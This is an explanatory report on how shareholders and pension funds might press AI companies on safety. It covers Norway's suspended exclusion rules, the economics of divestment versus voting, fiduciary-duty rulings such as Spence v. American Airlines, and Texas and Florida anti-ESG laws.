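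On 4 November, parliament voted to ask for a review of the fund's ethical rules and told the government to keep the fund broadly diversified, IPE reported. The governing Labour Party won the vote with support from parties on the right. The government denied acting out of concern about Washington, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. Ingrid Fiskaa of the Socialist Left Party said fear of President Trump's reaction had undoubtedly motivated the majority. Diversification and concern about Washington probably both played a part, since selling the technology companies would have made the fund less diversified and angered Washington.

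Under the interim rules, the Council on Ethics still sends Norges Bank risk assessments of companies based on the same criteria, but it no longer advises on exclusion, as its chair explains in the *Annual Report 2025*. The Council keeps these assessments secret, according to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. By mid-October 2026, the fund had not sold its shares in any company in response to the assessments. It can still sell shares for financial reasons, including risks that arise from a company's conduct.

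### The review committee's report

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its report on 15 October 2026. It proposed that when the Council finds a serious risk, Norges Bank normally try engagement first and exclude companies only if engagement fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The Council would remain independent and assess risks, but Norges Bank alone would choose the response. The fund would continue to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

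More than a decade earlier, a panel led by the finance scholar Elroy Dimson had proposed moving the Council into NBIM and having NBIM set out the steps it would take before excluding a company, IPE reported. Norway kept the Council separate, but in 2015 it moved the final decision on exclusions from the finance ministry to Norges Bank.

The committee also proposed letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers based in allied countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That proposal drew most of the public anger, but the change in who decides on exclusions matters more for AI. The committee's reasons for caution also apply to technology companies. It warned that other countries may increasingly see sales of shares on ethical grounds as political acts and take countermeasures against Norway, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag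 om regeländring*.

The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the proposals. According to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026), he argued that the old division of work had kept politics out of exclusion decisions. His argument has some merit, because the bank could cite an outside body's advice when it sold its shares in a company. Under the proposals, it would have to defend the decision as its own, and foreign governments could pressure it directly.

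Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, warned that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other large technology companies could in practice be largely shielded from exclusion. The committee did not propose a formal exemption for them. But Stoltenberg told Reuters that single decisions now have much greater consequences than before because the fund is concentrated in a few companies, and that his priority is to keep it broadly invested.

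The government has not yet accepted or rejected the report. It plans to present its own proposals in spring 2027, after a public consultation, and parliament will probably vote in the middle of that year. The interim rules apply until then.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a customer unhappy with a company can buy elsewhere, which he called exit, or try to make the company improve, which he called voice. He argued that voice carries more weight when the person complaining could leave, but that if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first and nobody remains to complain.

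When a shareholder sells, another investor buys the shares, so the company has the same money and the same number of shares as before. The sale can hurt the company only indirectly, mainly by lowering its share price, whereas losing a customer directly reduces its revenue.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare selling with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, a company can produce in a clean way, which costs more, or in a dirty way, which harms other people. Some investors give a little weight to other people's welfare, and the rest care only about money. Selling works as follows:

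1. Investors who care sell their shares in dirty companies.
2. The remaining investors have to hold more of these shares than they would like, which makes their portfolios riskier, so they pay less for them.
3. A company that wants a high share price becomes clean if the discount is larger than the cost of clean production.
4. As companies switch, fewer dirty shares remain for the other investors to absorb. The discount shrinks, and the remaining dirty companies have less reason to switch.

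Voting works differently because a majority can decide for the whole company. Suppose the clean method costs shareholders C in total and prevents harm of H to other people. An investor owns a fraction s of the company and gives other people's welfare a weight of λ, where 0 means she ignores it and 1 means she values it as much as her own. In a simplified version of the model, if her vote decides the result, she votes for the clean method when:

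λ × [H − (1 − s) × C] > s × C

The left side is the net gain to everyone else, after subtracting other shareholders' losses, multiplied by how much she cares about other people, and the right side is her own loss.

If the extra AI testing in the earlier example, which costs a company $20 billion, prevents $30 billion of expected harm to others, an investor with λ = 0.1 who owns 1 percent of the company compares a gain of $1.02 billion (the net gain to everyone else, multiplied by λ) with her own loss of $0.2 billion, and votes for the testing. With 10 percent of the company, she compares $1.2 billion with $2 billion and votes against. For a very small stake, the condition becomes H > C for any λ above zero. A majority of slightly altruistic, well-diversified investors would therefore choose the clean method exactly when it does more good than harm.

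This result requires that:

- investors who care at least a little hold a majority of the votes
- each has only a small part of her wealth in the company
- shareholders can vote on the question, and the company obeys the result
- they know roughly how large the harm and the cost are

If selfish investors hold the majority, voting achieves nothing, while selling might still lower the share price a little.

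Few AI companies come close to meeting these conditions. Founders control the votes at some of them, boards can usually ignore shareholder proposals that pass, and even outside shareholders have mostly voted against AI proposals. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the expected harm. So the model gives a good reason to prefer voting in principle, but it doesn't show that voting will work at these companies.

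### What selling does to the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return that investors demand for funding it. If selling raises this return, the company has to earn more on each new project, so it should build less. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). For a group of companies about as volatile as the market, their result is approximately:

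rise in cost of capital = market premium × w × γ ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. The targeted companies make up a fraction w of the market, and the investors who refuse to hold them own a fraction γ of all invested wealth. The correlation ρ measures how closely the targeted shares move with the others. If ρ is close to 1, the remaining investors can easily replace some of their other shares with targeted ones, so the price of the targeted shares hardly changes.

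Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that socially conscious investors hold about 2 percent of wealth, and found that selling shares changes the cost of capital by less than half a basis point (0.005 percentage points). Such investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

For one AI company, suppose that:

- it is worth $2 trillion, out of about $107 trillion for all listed shares
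- the market premium is 5 percent
- the correlation is 0.7
- its shares are twice as volatile as the market, which multiplies the formula's result by four
- investors value it at its expected cash flow divided by the cost of capital minus growth, and this difference is 3 percentage points

| Investors who refuse to hold the company | Rise in cost of capital (percentage points) | Fall in the company's value |
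|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund alone (1.5% of all shares) | 0.003 | $1.9 billion |
| A coalition with 15% | 0.034 | $22 billion |
| Half of all investors, by wealth | 0.19 | $120 billion |

A company that cared only about its share price would not pay for the $20 billion of extra testing to avoid losing $1.9 billion. It might do so to avoid losing $22 billion, but a coalition of investors large enough to cause that loss would need $16 trillion in equities, about ten times what the Norwegian fund holds. The table probably overstates the effect of selling, because investors can replace one AI company with a mix of similar technology shares that tracks it better than the whole market does.

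The formula assumes that other investors readily buy the shares being sold. If they don't, the price falls further. Index changes test this assumption, because funds that track an index must buy a company's shares when it joins. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by an average of more than 7 percent in the 1990s, but by less than 1 percent in the most recent decade studied. The market now seems to absorb very large trades with little change in price.

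Evidence from earlier boycotts is mixed, but most of it suggests that selling shares has little effect on their price. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) found that the campaign to sell shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on those companies' share prices. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk reported in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned about 3 percent a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that many investors had lowered their prices by avoiding them. But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi (2017) attributed this extra return to ordinary features of the companies, such as high profitability.

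Buyers of the fund's shares may care less about safety than the fund does, and proposals the fund would have supported would then lose by a wider margin.

### Conditional exclusion

Selling could still change a company's behavior if the company can avoid the sale, as Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier argue in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022). If investors refuse to hold any company in a harmful industry, no company in it gains anything by improving. Edmans and his coauthors propose holding a company that has taken corrective action and refusing to hold the others, so that executives can raise their company's share price by taking such action.

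Conditional exclusion has a drawback, because a higher share price also helps the improved company grow, and the company may still do harm. Edmans and his coauthors therefore find blanket exclusion better when the corrective action does little good compared with the harm from growth. Someone who thinks testing would remove much of the danger from frontier AI should prefer conditional exclusion, while someone who thinks any company building it is too dangerous, however carefully it tests its models, should prefer blanket exclusion.

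Norway's conduct criteria already worked in roughly this way, since a company excluded under them could return by changing its conduct, while a tobacco company could return only by leaving the tobacco business. For AI, a fund could announce that it will hold only developers that have an outside evaluator test each new model before release. But the incentive can't be larger than the price effect, so Norway alone would still create an incentive of only about $1.9 billion for a measure that costs $20 billion. The threat of exclusion would be enough to secure only much cheaper measures.

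### Stigma

An exclusion can also damage a company's reputation. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury argued in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013) that stigma was likely to hurt fossil fuel companies more than the sale of their shares. A stigmatized company may find it harder to recruit staff, win public contracts or keep political support. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, so stigma might hurt them more than it hurts an oil company.

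Norway's exclusions were unusually influential because the Council published long, careful investigations. Its work became a guide for hundreds of other investors, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. If enough of them exclude the same companies, the 1.5 percent in the table grows. The American reaction to the Caterpillar sale also suggests that an exclusion can have effects far beyond the money involved, though it doesn't show that Caterpillar changed anything.

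The interim rules remove most of this effect, because a secret assessment can't stigmatize a company. The committee's proposal to publish exclusions would restore part of it. But if Norges Bank handles most cases through private engagement, the public may never learn what the Council found.

### AkademikerPension and SpaceX

Refusing to buy new shares is different from selling existing ones, because the money from new shares goes to the company. An investor who does not buy new shares in a stock market listing withholds money that the company could spend on chips, data centers and staff.

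AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund with about $25 billion, did this when SpaceX listed in June 2026. AkademikerPension's *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026) gives three groups of reasons:

- **Control.** Elon Musk would have 85.1 percent of the votes with 42.5 percent of the economic interest, on the permanent terms that American pension officials had already criticized.
- **Workers.** SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas had 4.3 injuries per 100 employees in 2024, six times the median for comparable space companies. In 2022 the company dismissed eight employees who had criticized its workplace culture.
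- **Price.** The fund thought SpaceX could not be worth more than $1 trillion even on optimistic assumptions, against an expected value of $1.8 trillion.

AkademikerPension did not try to talk to SpaceX before excluding it. The fund judged that Musk's permanent control made the company immune to shareholder pressure, and that its experience at Tesla supported this. Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* reports that the fund had already excluded Tesla in 2025 over conflicts with European unions. Excluding SpaceX was sensible because the fund had very little influence there to lose.

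AkademikerPension's exclusion of SpaceX also covers shares bought later from other investors, as The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX* reported, and it binds the fund's external managers. Anders Schelde, the fund's investment chief, accepted that returns might differ from the market's in the short term, according to European Pensions' *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*. The fund would have excluded SpaceX even at a lower valuation. None of its reasons concerned the safety of xAI's models.

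AkademikerPension's refusal made no visible difference to SpaceX. If the pension fund had put 1 percent of its assets into the listing, it would have supplied $250 million, or 0.3 percent of the $85.7 billion that SpaceX raised. Popular companies can easily replace a buyer. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered, so on paper it could have lost five sixths of that demand and still sold every share at the same price. The real margin was probably smaller, because investors often order more than they want.

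Refusing to provide new money should have more effect when a company struggles to raise it, for example after a fall in AI shares. It has less effect at Microsoft or Alphabet, which can pay for much of their investment from profits. These companies also borrow, so a fund can deny them money by refusing to buy their new bonds. Index funds that buy Anthropic shares from earlier investors give the company no money directly, although early investors may pay more if they know that index funds will buy later.

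### Dialogue without the threat of exclusion

A fund that can't exclude a company probably has less influence in talks with it, as Hirschman's theory predicts. For instance, the climate letters that led more companies to set targets also reminded them that they could lose their place in an index. How much influence the fund loses depends on the company.

Norway's threat to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet was weak even before the suspension. The fund's mandate ties it to an index, a sale would have done the companies little harm, and they could see that it would cause Norway political trouble. Stoltenberg has now said publicly that he wants to avoid a sale. The suspension mainly removed the threat that the Council would publish a finding about a company. The fund could recover some of that leverage, without selling any shares, by publishing its own criticism of a company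 and voting against the directors responsible.

The loss is probably greater at smaller AI companies and at those that need new money. Norway could sell a $500 million holding without noticeably affecting its returns, so a smaller company had more reason to believe the threat of exclusion. Bad publicity from a large investor could also harm the next share sale of a company that needs money.

Supporters of the suspension could reply that an owner that can't sell its shares has more reason to work for change, and that the company knows it will face the same voter every year. This holds only if the owner votes against the board when talks fail. On AI, Norway's fund has sided with the boards of Meta and Alphabet more often than not, so its continued ownership has put little pressure on either company.

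The committee's plan could strengthen the fund's position if Norges Bank made a specific request, set a deadline and kept a real chance of exclusion at the end, as Edmans and his coauthors suggest. But the bank would both conduct the talks and judge whether they had failed, and with a company as large as Microsoft, it would always have a reason to extend them for another year.

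## Fiduciary duty in the American Airlines and New York City cases

People who manage money for others have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and prudently for them. Opponents of ESG investing have used this duty to challenge climate decisions in court, and they could use it against votes on AI. A Texas judge ruled in 2025 that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees by tolerating a fund manager's climate votes. New York courts dismissed a challenge to pension funds that had sold their fossil fuel shares. Neither case settles what a public fund may ask of an AI company.

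### Loyalty, prudence and the governing law

The duty of loyalty concerns a trustee's motives, so a trustee who hires a fund manager as a favor to a friend is disloyal even if the manager does well. The duty of prudence concerns the care she takes. If she buys an investment without researching it, she is imprudent even if she wants only the best for the members.

Which law imposes these duties depends on the fund:

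- **Private plans in the United States** come under ERISA, the federal law on employers' plans. Fiduciaries must act solely in the interest of members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable costs. As the Federal Register's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020) recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2014 that this means financial benefits.
- **American public funds** follow state constitutions and statutes, many of which use similar words. California's constitution also puts a retirement board's duty to its members above any other duty.
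- **Norway's fund** follows the mandate that the finance ministry sets under an act of parliament. No Norwegian has a personal account in it, so no member could bring a case like the two below.

These duties cover votes as well as purchases. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, wrote in a 1988 letter that deciding how to vote a plan's shares is a fiduciary act, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Although ERISA doesn't bind public funds, state judges draw on ERISA cases, as they did in New York.

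### Spence v. American Airlines

Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the airline in 2023 on behalf of members of its 401(k) plans, in which each employee has their own retirement account. BlackRock managed about $11 billion of the plans' money and voted the shares. Spence argued that the airline should have stopped BlackRock from using employees' savings to pursue climate goals, as he thought BlackRock had done by backing Engine No. 1's board candidates at Exxon.

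In his January 2025 ruling on liability in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.*, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the prudence claim because courts judge prudence by what similar fiduciaries do. Spence could not name a similar fiduciary that had dropped BlackRock over the Exxon vote, taken back its voting rights, or intervened before the vote. The airline also had an outside consultant and checked its managers more thoroughly than many large plans did. O'Connor called this outcome shocking and blamed an "incestuous" industry for setting its own low standard.

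Common practice is no defense to a loyalty claim, and there O'Connor ruled for Spence. He relied on evidence that:

- BlackRock owned about 5 percent of the airline's stock and held some $400 million of its debt.
- One employee both oversaw BlackRock's work for the plan and managed the airline's own dealings with BlackRock.
- BlackRock repeatedly failed to send the quarterly statements about its votes that its contract required, and that employee testified falsely that it had sent them.
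- Airline officials praised BlackRock's climate aims in emails without giving a financial reason.
- The plan's committee did not discuss BlackRock's voting until after Spence sued.

O'Connor allowed fiduciaries to consider social or environmental risks for financial reasons. In one of his examples, an oil company pays for schools in a country where it has oil fields. An investor may buy the company's shares because it reasonably believes this spending makes the government less likely to seize the fields, but not because it thinks the company owes something to society. An investor who gives a financial reason must have "a sound basis" for it.

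The judge is less clear about mixed motives. In one passage, any non-financial aim makes a vote improper, even if the investor also expects some financial benefit. In another, the plaintiff has to show that outside interests were the primary motive. Most funds that support AI safety proposals would probably have both financial and non-financial reasons, so they can't tell from the opinion whether their votes would be proper.

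The ruling is convincing on the airline's conflicts of interest but much less so on ESG. O'Connor wrote that ESG investments often underperform by about 10 percent, but the BlackRock funds in the plan tracked ordinary indexes, so BlackRock's opinions did not change what they held. He also condemned the Exxon vote because it threatened Exxon's profits, although an index fund owns hundreds of other companies that climate change might harm.

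The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas issued its final judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025) on 30 September. Judge O'Connor awarded no damages because Spence had not shown that the plan lost money. Exxon's shares fell after the vote but quickly recovered. But he permanently barred the airline from allowing voting, shareholder proposals or other stewardship on the plan's behalf for non-financial aims. The airline must also appoint two independent members to the plan's committee for five years, and certify every year that its managers vote solely to maximize long-term returns.

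In February 2026, O'Connor refused to reconsider and gave the airline 150 days to comply, according to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026). The airline could then have appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, but no public report of an appeal appears to exist. Other judges are free to disagree with a single trial court's ruling.

O'Connor also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million in fees. The award may encourage more lawsuits, because lawyers can now expect payment even when the members they represent recover nothing.

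### Wong v. New York City Employees' Retirement System

Three New York City pension funds, which serve city employees, teachers and school staff, voted in 2021 to sell their shares in companies that own fossil fuel reserves, and finished selling in 2022. The funds have more than 630,000 current and future beneficiaries. Four public employees and an Oklahoma advocacy group sued in May 2023, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYC Pension Funds Lawsuit Challenging Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2023). The plaintiffs claimed that the trustees had broken their duty by moving money from fossil fuels into "green" investments.

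A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, and a state appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously upheld the dismissal in *Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys* (2025). The plaintiffs had defined-benefit pensions, which pay a fixed amount every month however the fund's investments perform. The sale had not injured them, so under New York law they had no standing, or right to sue. The court relied partly on *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court used the same reasoning to dismiss a suit under ERISA. The plaintiffs could lose money only if the funds ran short and the city couldn't cover the gap, and they had no evidence that this might happen.

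The appeals court added that investment decisions belong to "politically accountable trustees" and that neither the legislature nor the courts may encroach on them. It cited a 1975 case in which the state's highest court struck down a law ordering the state comptroller to buy bonds to help save New York City from bankruptcy.

On 21 October 2025, the state's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, which ended the lawsuit. Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, called this "a clear and decisive victory" (NYC Comptroller, 2025). But no court ever decided whether selling the shares was loyal or prudent, or tested the trustees' financial case, which was based on a review of the risk that fossil fuel reserves would lose their value.

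*Wong* also leaves open who else could sue. A member of a 401(k)-style public plan bears investment losses personally, as Spence's coworkers did, and would have a stronger claim to standing. Taxpayers make up a shortfall in a defined-benefit fund, but none were plaintiffs in the case. Courts in other states may treat standing differently, or a state official may be able to sue without standing.

For now, *Wong* gives New York's trustees a good deal of protection if they vote for AI safety proposals. A retiree who couldn't show an injury from the sale of a whole industry's shares would be very unlikely to show one from a vote on a report.

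### Tests for non-financial aims

Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff proposed the most influential American test in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020). They distinguish "risk-return ESG", which uses environmental or social factors to earn more for a given level of risk, from "collateral benefits ESG", which aims to help outsiders or to follow the trustee's own ethics. Under their test, a trustee may practise risk-return ESG if she reasonably concludes that it will benefit members financially and that benefit is her only motive, but a pension trustee may not practise collateral benefits ESG.

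The UK Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, was more permissive in *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014). It thought trustees should take account of anything financially material. They may also act on a non-financial concern if:

1. they have good reason to think that members would share the concern, and
2. the decision doesn't risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

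Trustees could satisfy the first condition with a survey, or sometimes by pointing to a treaty that reflects wide agreement. The Commission expected that a court would want trustees to stick to financial factors if members were likely to disagree sharply.

American rules for private plans have changed with each administration. The current version dates from the Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022). Fiduciaries may not put other goals ahead of members' financial interests, but the rule mentions that climate change and other ESG factors can affect risk and return. If two choices would serve the plan's finances equally well, a tiebreaker provision lets the fiduciary pick the one that also benefits others.

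On 23 November 2026, the Department of Labor proposed a stricter rule that would require fiduciaries to act with the exclusive purpose of "maximizing" members' financial interests, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. The proposal would remove the tiebreaker and the sentence on ESG factors. Fiduciaries could still consider any factor they reasonably find relevant to risk and return. The same standard would apply to votes and private meetings with companies.

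K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026) notes that even the first Trump administration's rule kept a version of the tiebreaker. The Labor Department's proposal would also restore a statement that plans need not vote every proxy. A cautious private plan could then easily avoid shareholder proposals on AI by abstaining. The department will take comments for 60 days after official publication.

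As You Sow objects to the change in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). As written, the rule would still allow fiduciaries to make financial arguments for AI safety. The greater danger is probably that they become too nervous to do so. Officials expect the rule to make ESG funds a rare choice, according to Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026).

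### Four requests to an AI company

A fund might ask an AI company to publish its safety incidents, create a board safety committee, accept outside audits, or delay a model. The table below gives the smallest reduction in the chance of a serious accident that would justify each request. It reuses the earlier example, in which an accident destroys a $2 trillion company and costs a fund that owns 1 percent of it $160 billion across its portfolio. The costs are invented.

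| Request | Cost to the company | Fall needed, counting only the company | Fall needed, counting the fund's whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | $2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000,000 |
| Publish incidents | $10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,600,000 |
| Outside audits | $50 million | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 320,000 |
| Delay a model | $20 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 800 |

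**Publishing incidents** is easy to defend because investors can't value a risk they don't know about. The argument is a little weaker for an index fund, which will keep the shares whatever it learns, but the fund can use the information when it votes on directors. Disclosure can have hidden costs, so the fund should ask for reporting that doesn't help attackers or reveal trade secrets. If disclosure led to $1 billion in additional lawsuits, the required fall would be about 1 in 2,000.

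A safety committee costs little, and Delaware law gives directors their own reason to want one. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court noted that the board had no committee responsible for food safety. Boeing's directors later settled a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million. But a company that already has a suitable committee gains almost nothing from a second one, and a trustee would struggle to justify demanding it.

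**Outside audits** could prevent the company from releasing a product it later has to withdraw, and could reassure large customers. The fund can make this case without mentioning humanity or the rest of its portfolio. But an auditor might leak secrets or delay a release, and if each audit delayed a release by months, this request would amount to the next one.

**Delaying a model** is where the tests matter, because the legal argument depends on how much safer the delay makes things:

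- If the chance of an accident falls by more than 1 in 100, the delay is good for the company's own shareholders, and every test permits the request. The fund would need good evidence, since few safety measures are likely to help that much.
- If it falls by between 1 in 800 and 1 in 100, the company loses but the fund gains.
- If it falls by less than 1 in 800, the fund loses money and only people outside it gain.

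The middle case is the hardest to judge. ERISA protects the benefits members receive from the plan, and these depend on the whole portfolio. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's test seems to allow the request for the same reason, as long as the trustee can support her estimates and has no other motive. But O'Connor wrote that pushing Exxon to cut production made no more sense than pressing Microsoft to sell less software. He would probably say the same of a fund that asked Microsoft to hold back a profitable model. So a fund that relies on portfolio-wide reasoning has a respectable argument, but one that American courts have not accepted.

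In the last case, an American private plan cannot lawfully make the request, but the request could be lawful under the UK test. The fund's share of the cost is $200 million, about 0.01 percent of $1.6 trillion in equities, which is hardly a significant detriment. Trustees would still need good reason to think that members agree. Nearly all members presumably oppose AI disasters, but many might doubt that a delay by one company would prevent one, so trustees should ask members about the delay itself.

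Norway's fund could not make such a request under its present mandate, but its owner can change the mandate. Parliament decides on Norwegians' behalf what the fund should do besides earn money, so NBIM has less need to guess at their views.

A request whose cost is acceptable could also be challenged over its motive. O'Connor used BlackRock's public letters and the airline's internal emails as evidence of their motives. Public officials can warn about AI in their own names rather than for their funds, as those who wrote to Anthropic did, but a plaintiff could later quote the warnings. A trustee who wants a vote to survive a challenge should record the financial reasons before casting it. This is more pressing in states whose statutes limit votes to financial factors.

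### Whether ignoring AI risk is imprudent

Fiduciary duty may also require some attention to AI. In a 2005 report for a United Nations finance program, the law firm Freshfields argued that considering ESG factors to predict financial performance was clearly permissible and arguably required. The New York City funds similarly described climate change as a financial risk they had to manage.

The argument has some force for AI because large funds have so much money in AI companies. A trustee of such a fund who never asked what could go wrong at these companies would have trouble showing she had been careful.

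Prudence requires a fiduciary to consider AI risk, but she may decide to do nothing about it. In June 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a suit against Quest Diagnostics over two poor investments in its 401(k) plan. The judges wrote that ERISA is "mostly concerned with process, not outcomes", according to Simpson Thacher's *Third Circuit* (2026). A fund that studied AI risk and voted against every safety proposal would probably be legally safe.

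Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also reject the claim that prudence requires ESG investing, partly because share prices may already reflect the risks. This is a better objection to selling AI shares than to voting them. If the price already reflects the risk of an accident, the fund can't expect to profit by selling, but it would still gain from making the accident less likely.

Lawsuits over neglected risks have had little success so far. Mark McVeigh, an Australian, sued his pension fund, Rest, for failing to manage climate risk. Rest settled in 2020 and acknowledged that climate change was a material financial risk, so no court ruled on the claim. In England, two academics tried to sue the directors of their pension scheme, partly over its fossil fuel investments. The Court of Appeal blocked the case in 2023, in part because they had not shown that those investments had cost the scheme money.

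A suit over AI would meet the same obstacles. Under *Wong*, a New York retiree with a fixed pension couldn't sue trustees either for ignoring AI or for worrying about it too much. Under *Spence*, courts compare fiduciaries with each other, so a fund that ignores AI risk meets the standard if hardly any other fund examines it. The standard would change as more funds adopt AI policies, so early adopters have some influence over what the law later expects of other funds.

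## Texas and Florida laws against ESG investing

Trustees in some American states must follow laws against ESG investing. Texas passed Senate Bill 13 in 2021 to keep state money away from financial companies that "boycott" the energy industry. Florida's House Bill 3, from 2023, limits public funds to financial factors when they invest or vote. Neither law is about AI, but Florida's would govern a fund's vote on an AI safety audit, and another state could adapt the Texas law to protect AI companies from investor pressure.

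### How Senate Bill 13 works

Under the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to state contracts with and investments in certain companies*, a financial company boycotts an energy company if it refuses to deal with it, ends business with it, or takes "any action" intended to penalize it. The reason must be that the energy company produces or uses fossil fuels and has not pledged to exceed the environmental standards in the law. Actions with an "ordinary business purpose" do not count. The law then works in four steps:

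1. The state comptroller lists the publicly traded financial companies that he thinks are boycotting. He can ask a company to deny it in writing, and the law presumes a boycott if he gets no answer within 60 days.
2. Six state funds, including those for teachers and state employees, warn the listed companies whose securities they own.
3. Each company has 90 days to stop.
4. If it doesn't, the fund must normally sell half of its securities in the company within 180 days of the warning and the rest within 360 days.

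A fund can keep shares it owns through a mutual fund or private equity fund. It can also ignore any requirement it finds inconsistent with its fiduciary duty. But retirees cannot sue a fund for breach of that duty over anything it does under the law, and those who try must pay the other side's legal costs.

The law also requires companies with at least ten employees to state in public contracts worth $100,000 or more that they do not boycott energy companies.

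Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas declared the Texas law unconstitutional on 3 February 2026, in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, but the state can still enforce it for now. He thought the law's phrase "any action" could include speech, such as campaigning against fossil fuels, and that companies could not tell what would put them on the list. The comptroller had listed companies that gave ordinary business reasons for their conduct, without explaining why he rejected those reasons. He had also said that companies could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing.

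The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit suspended Albright's order on 29 May. Only Judge James Ho gave reasons. In his concurrence to *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), he wrote that the law is "about spending, not speech", because a listed company can still say whatever it likes. The two other judges, both Democratic appointees, joined the order but not his opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). When the court heard the appeal on 5 November, the panel said there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law, according to Brewer's *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled since.

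A state could protect AI developers in the same way by replacing "environmental standards" with "safety standards" in such a law. Few laws set safety standards for AI models, so an asset manager that pressed for almost any precaution would be asking for more than the law requires. If it voted against directors who refused, the state could add it to the list.

### An AI audit under House Bill 3

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to government and corporate activism* (2023) regulates the public funds themselves. It allows a retirement board to consider only "pecuniary factors" when it votes its shares or decides whether to vote. These are factors that the board "prudently determines" will have a material effect on an investment's risk or returns over an appropriate period. The definition excludes furthering any social, political or ideological interest.

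Suppose a shareholder proposal asks a $2 trillion AI company to accept outside safety audits that cost $50 million. If a fund's board believes there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that destroys the company, the expected loss is $20 billion, which is hard to call immaterial. If audits would lower the chance to 0.9 percent, they are worth $2 billion to shareholders, or 40 times their cost, and the board could vote for the proposal. If the board thinks the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only $2 million, and the board should ignore the risk.

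The board's reasons matter as much as its vote:

| Reason for the vote | Whether the law allows it |
|---|---|
| For the audit, because an accident could ruin the company | Yes, if the board has evidence that the risk is material |
| For the audit, because an accident could damage the fund's other shares | Probably, though the definition refers to "an investment" rather than the portfolio |
| For the audit, because an accident could kill people | No |
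| Against the audit, because the board opposes regulating AI | No |

A Florida board may not support or oppose AI safety proposals for political reasons, and it needs a financial reason even to abstain.

A pension fund's board makes the initial decision on which factors count as financial. It must report on its voting policies every two years, and Florida's Department of Management Services refers noncompliance to the attorney general, who can ask a court to stop the violation. A state politician can therefore challenge the trustees of a local firefighters' fund on their judgment. The attorney general also helps decide how the main state pension fund votes, as one of its three trustees with the governor and the chief financial officer.

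A court would probably ask how carefully the board reached its view, since the law uses the word "prudently". The easiest evidence to defend would be the AI risks the company lists in its annual report, along with an estimate of what an accident would cost.

Asset managers that invest for Florida's state fund must certify each year that they use only pecuniary factors, and the attorney general can sue over a false certificate. When they write to companies about social, political or ideological interests, they must also include a disclaimer that they do not speak for the people of Florida. A manager that wrote to an AI company about catastrophic risk might add the disclaimer to be safe, and the company would then know that the letter was not written on behalf of one of the manager's large clients.

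### BlackRock's retreat

On 19 March 2024, the Texas Permanent School Fund, which helps pay for the state's public schools, withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock. That was 16 percent of the $53 billion fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas School Fund Pulls $8.5 Billion Investment From BlackRock* (2024). Aaron Kinsey, who chairs the State Board of Education, said the fund was complying with Senate Bill 13.

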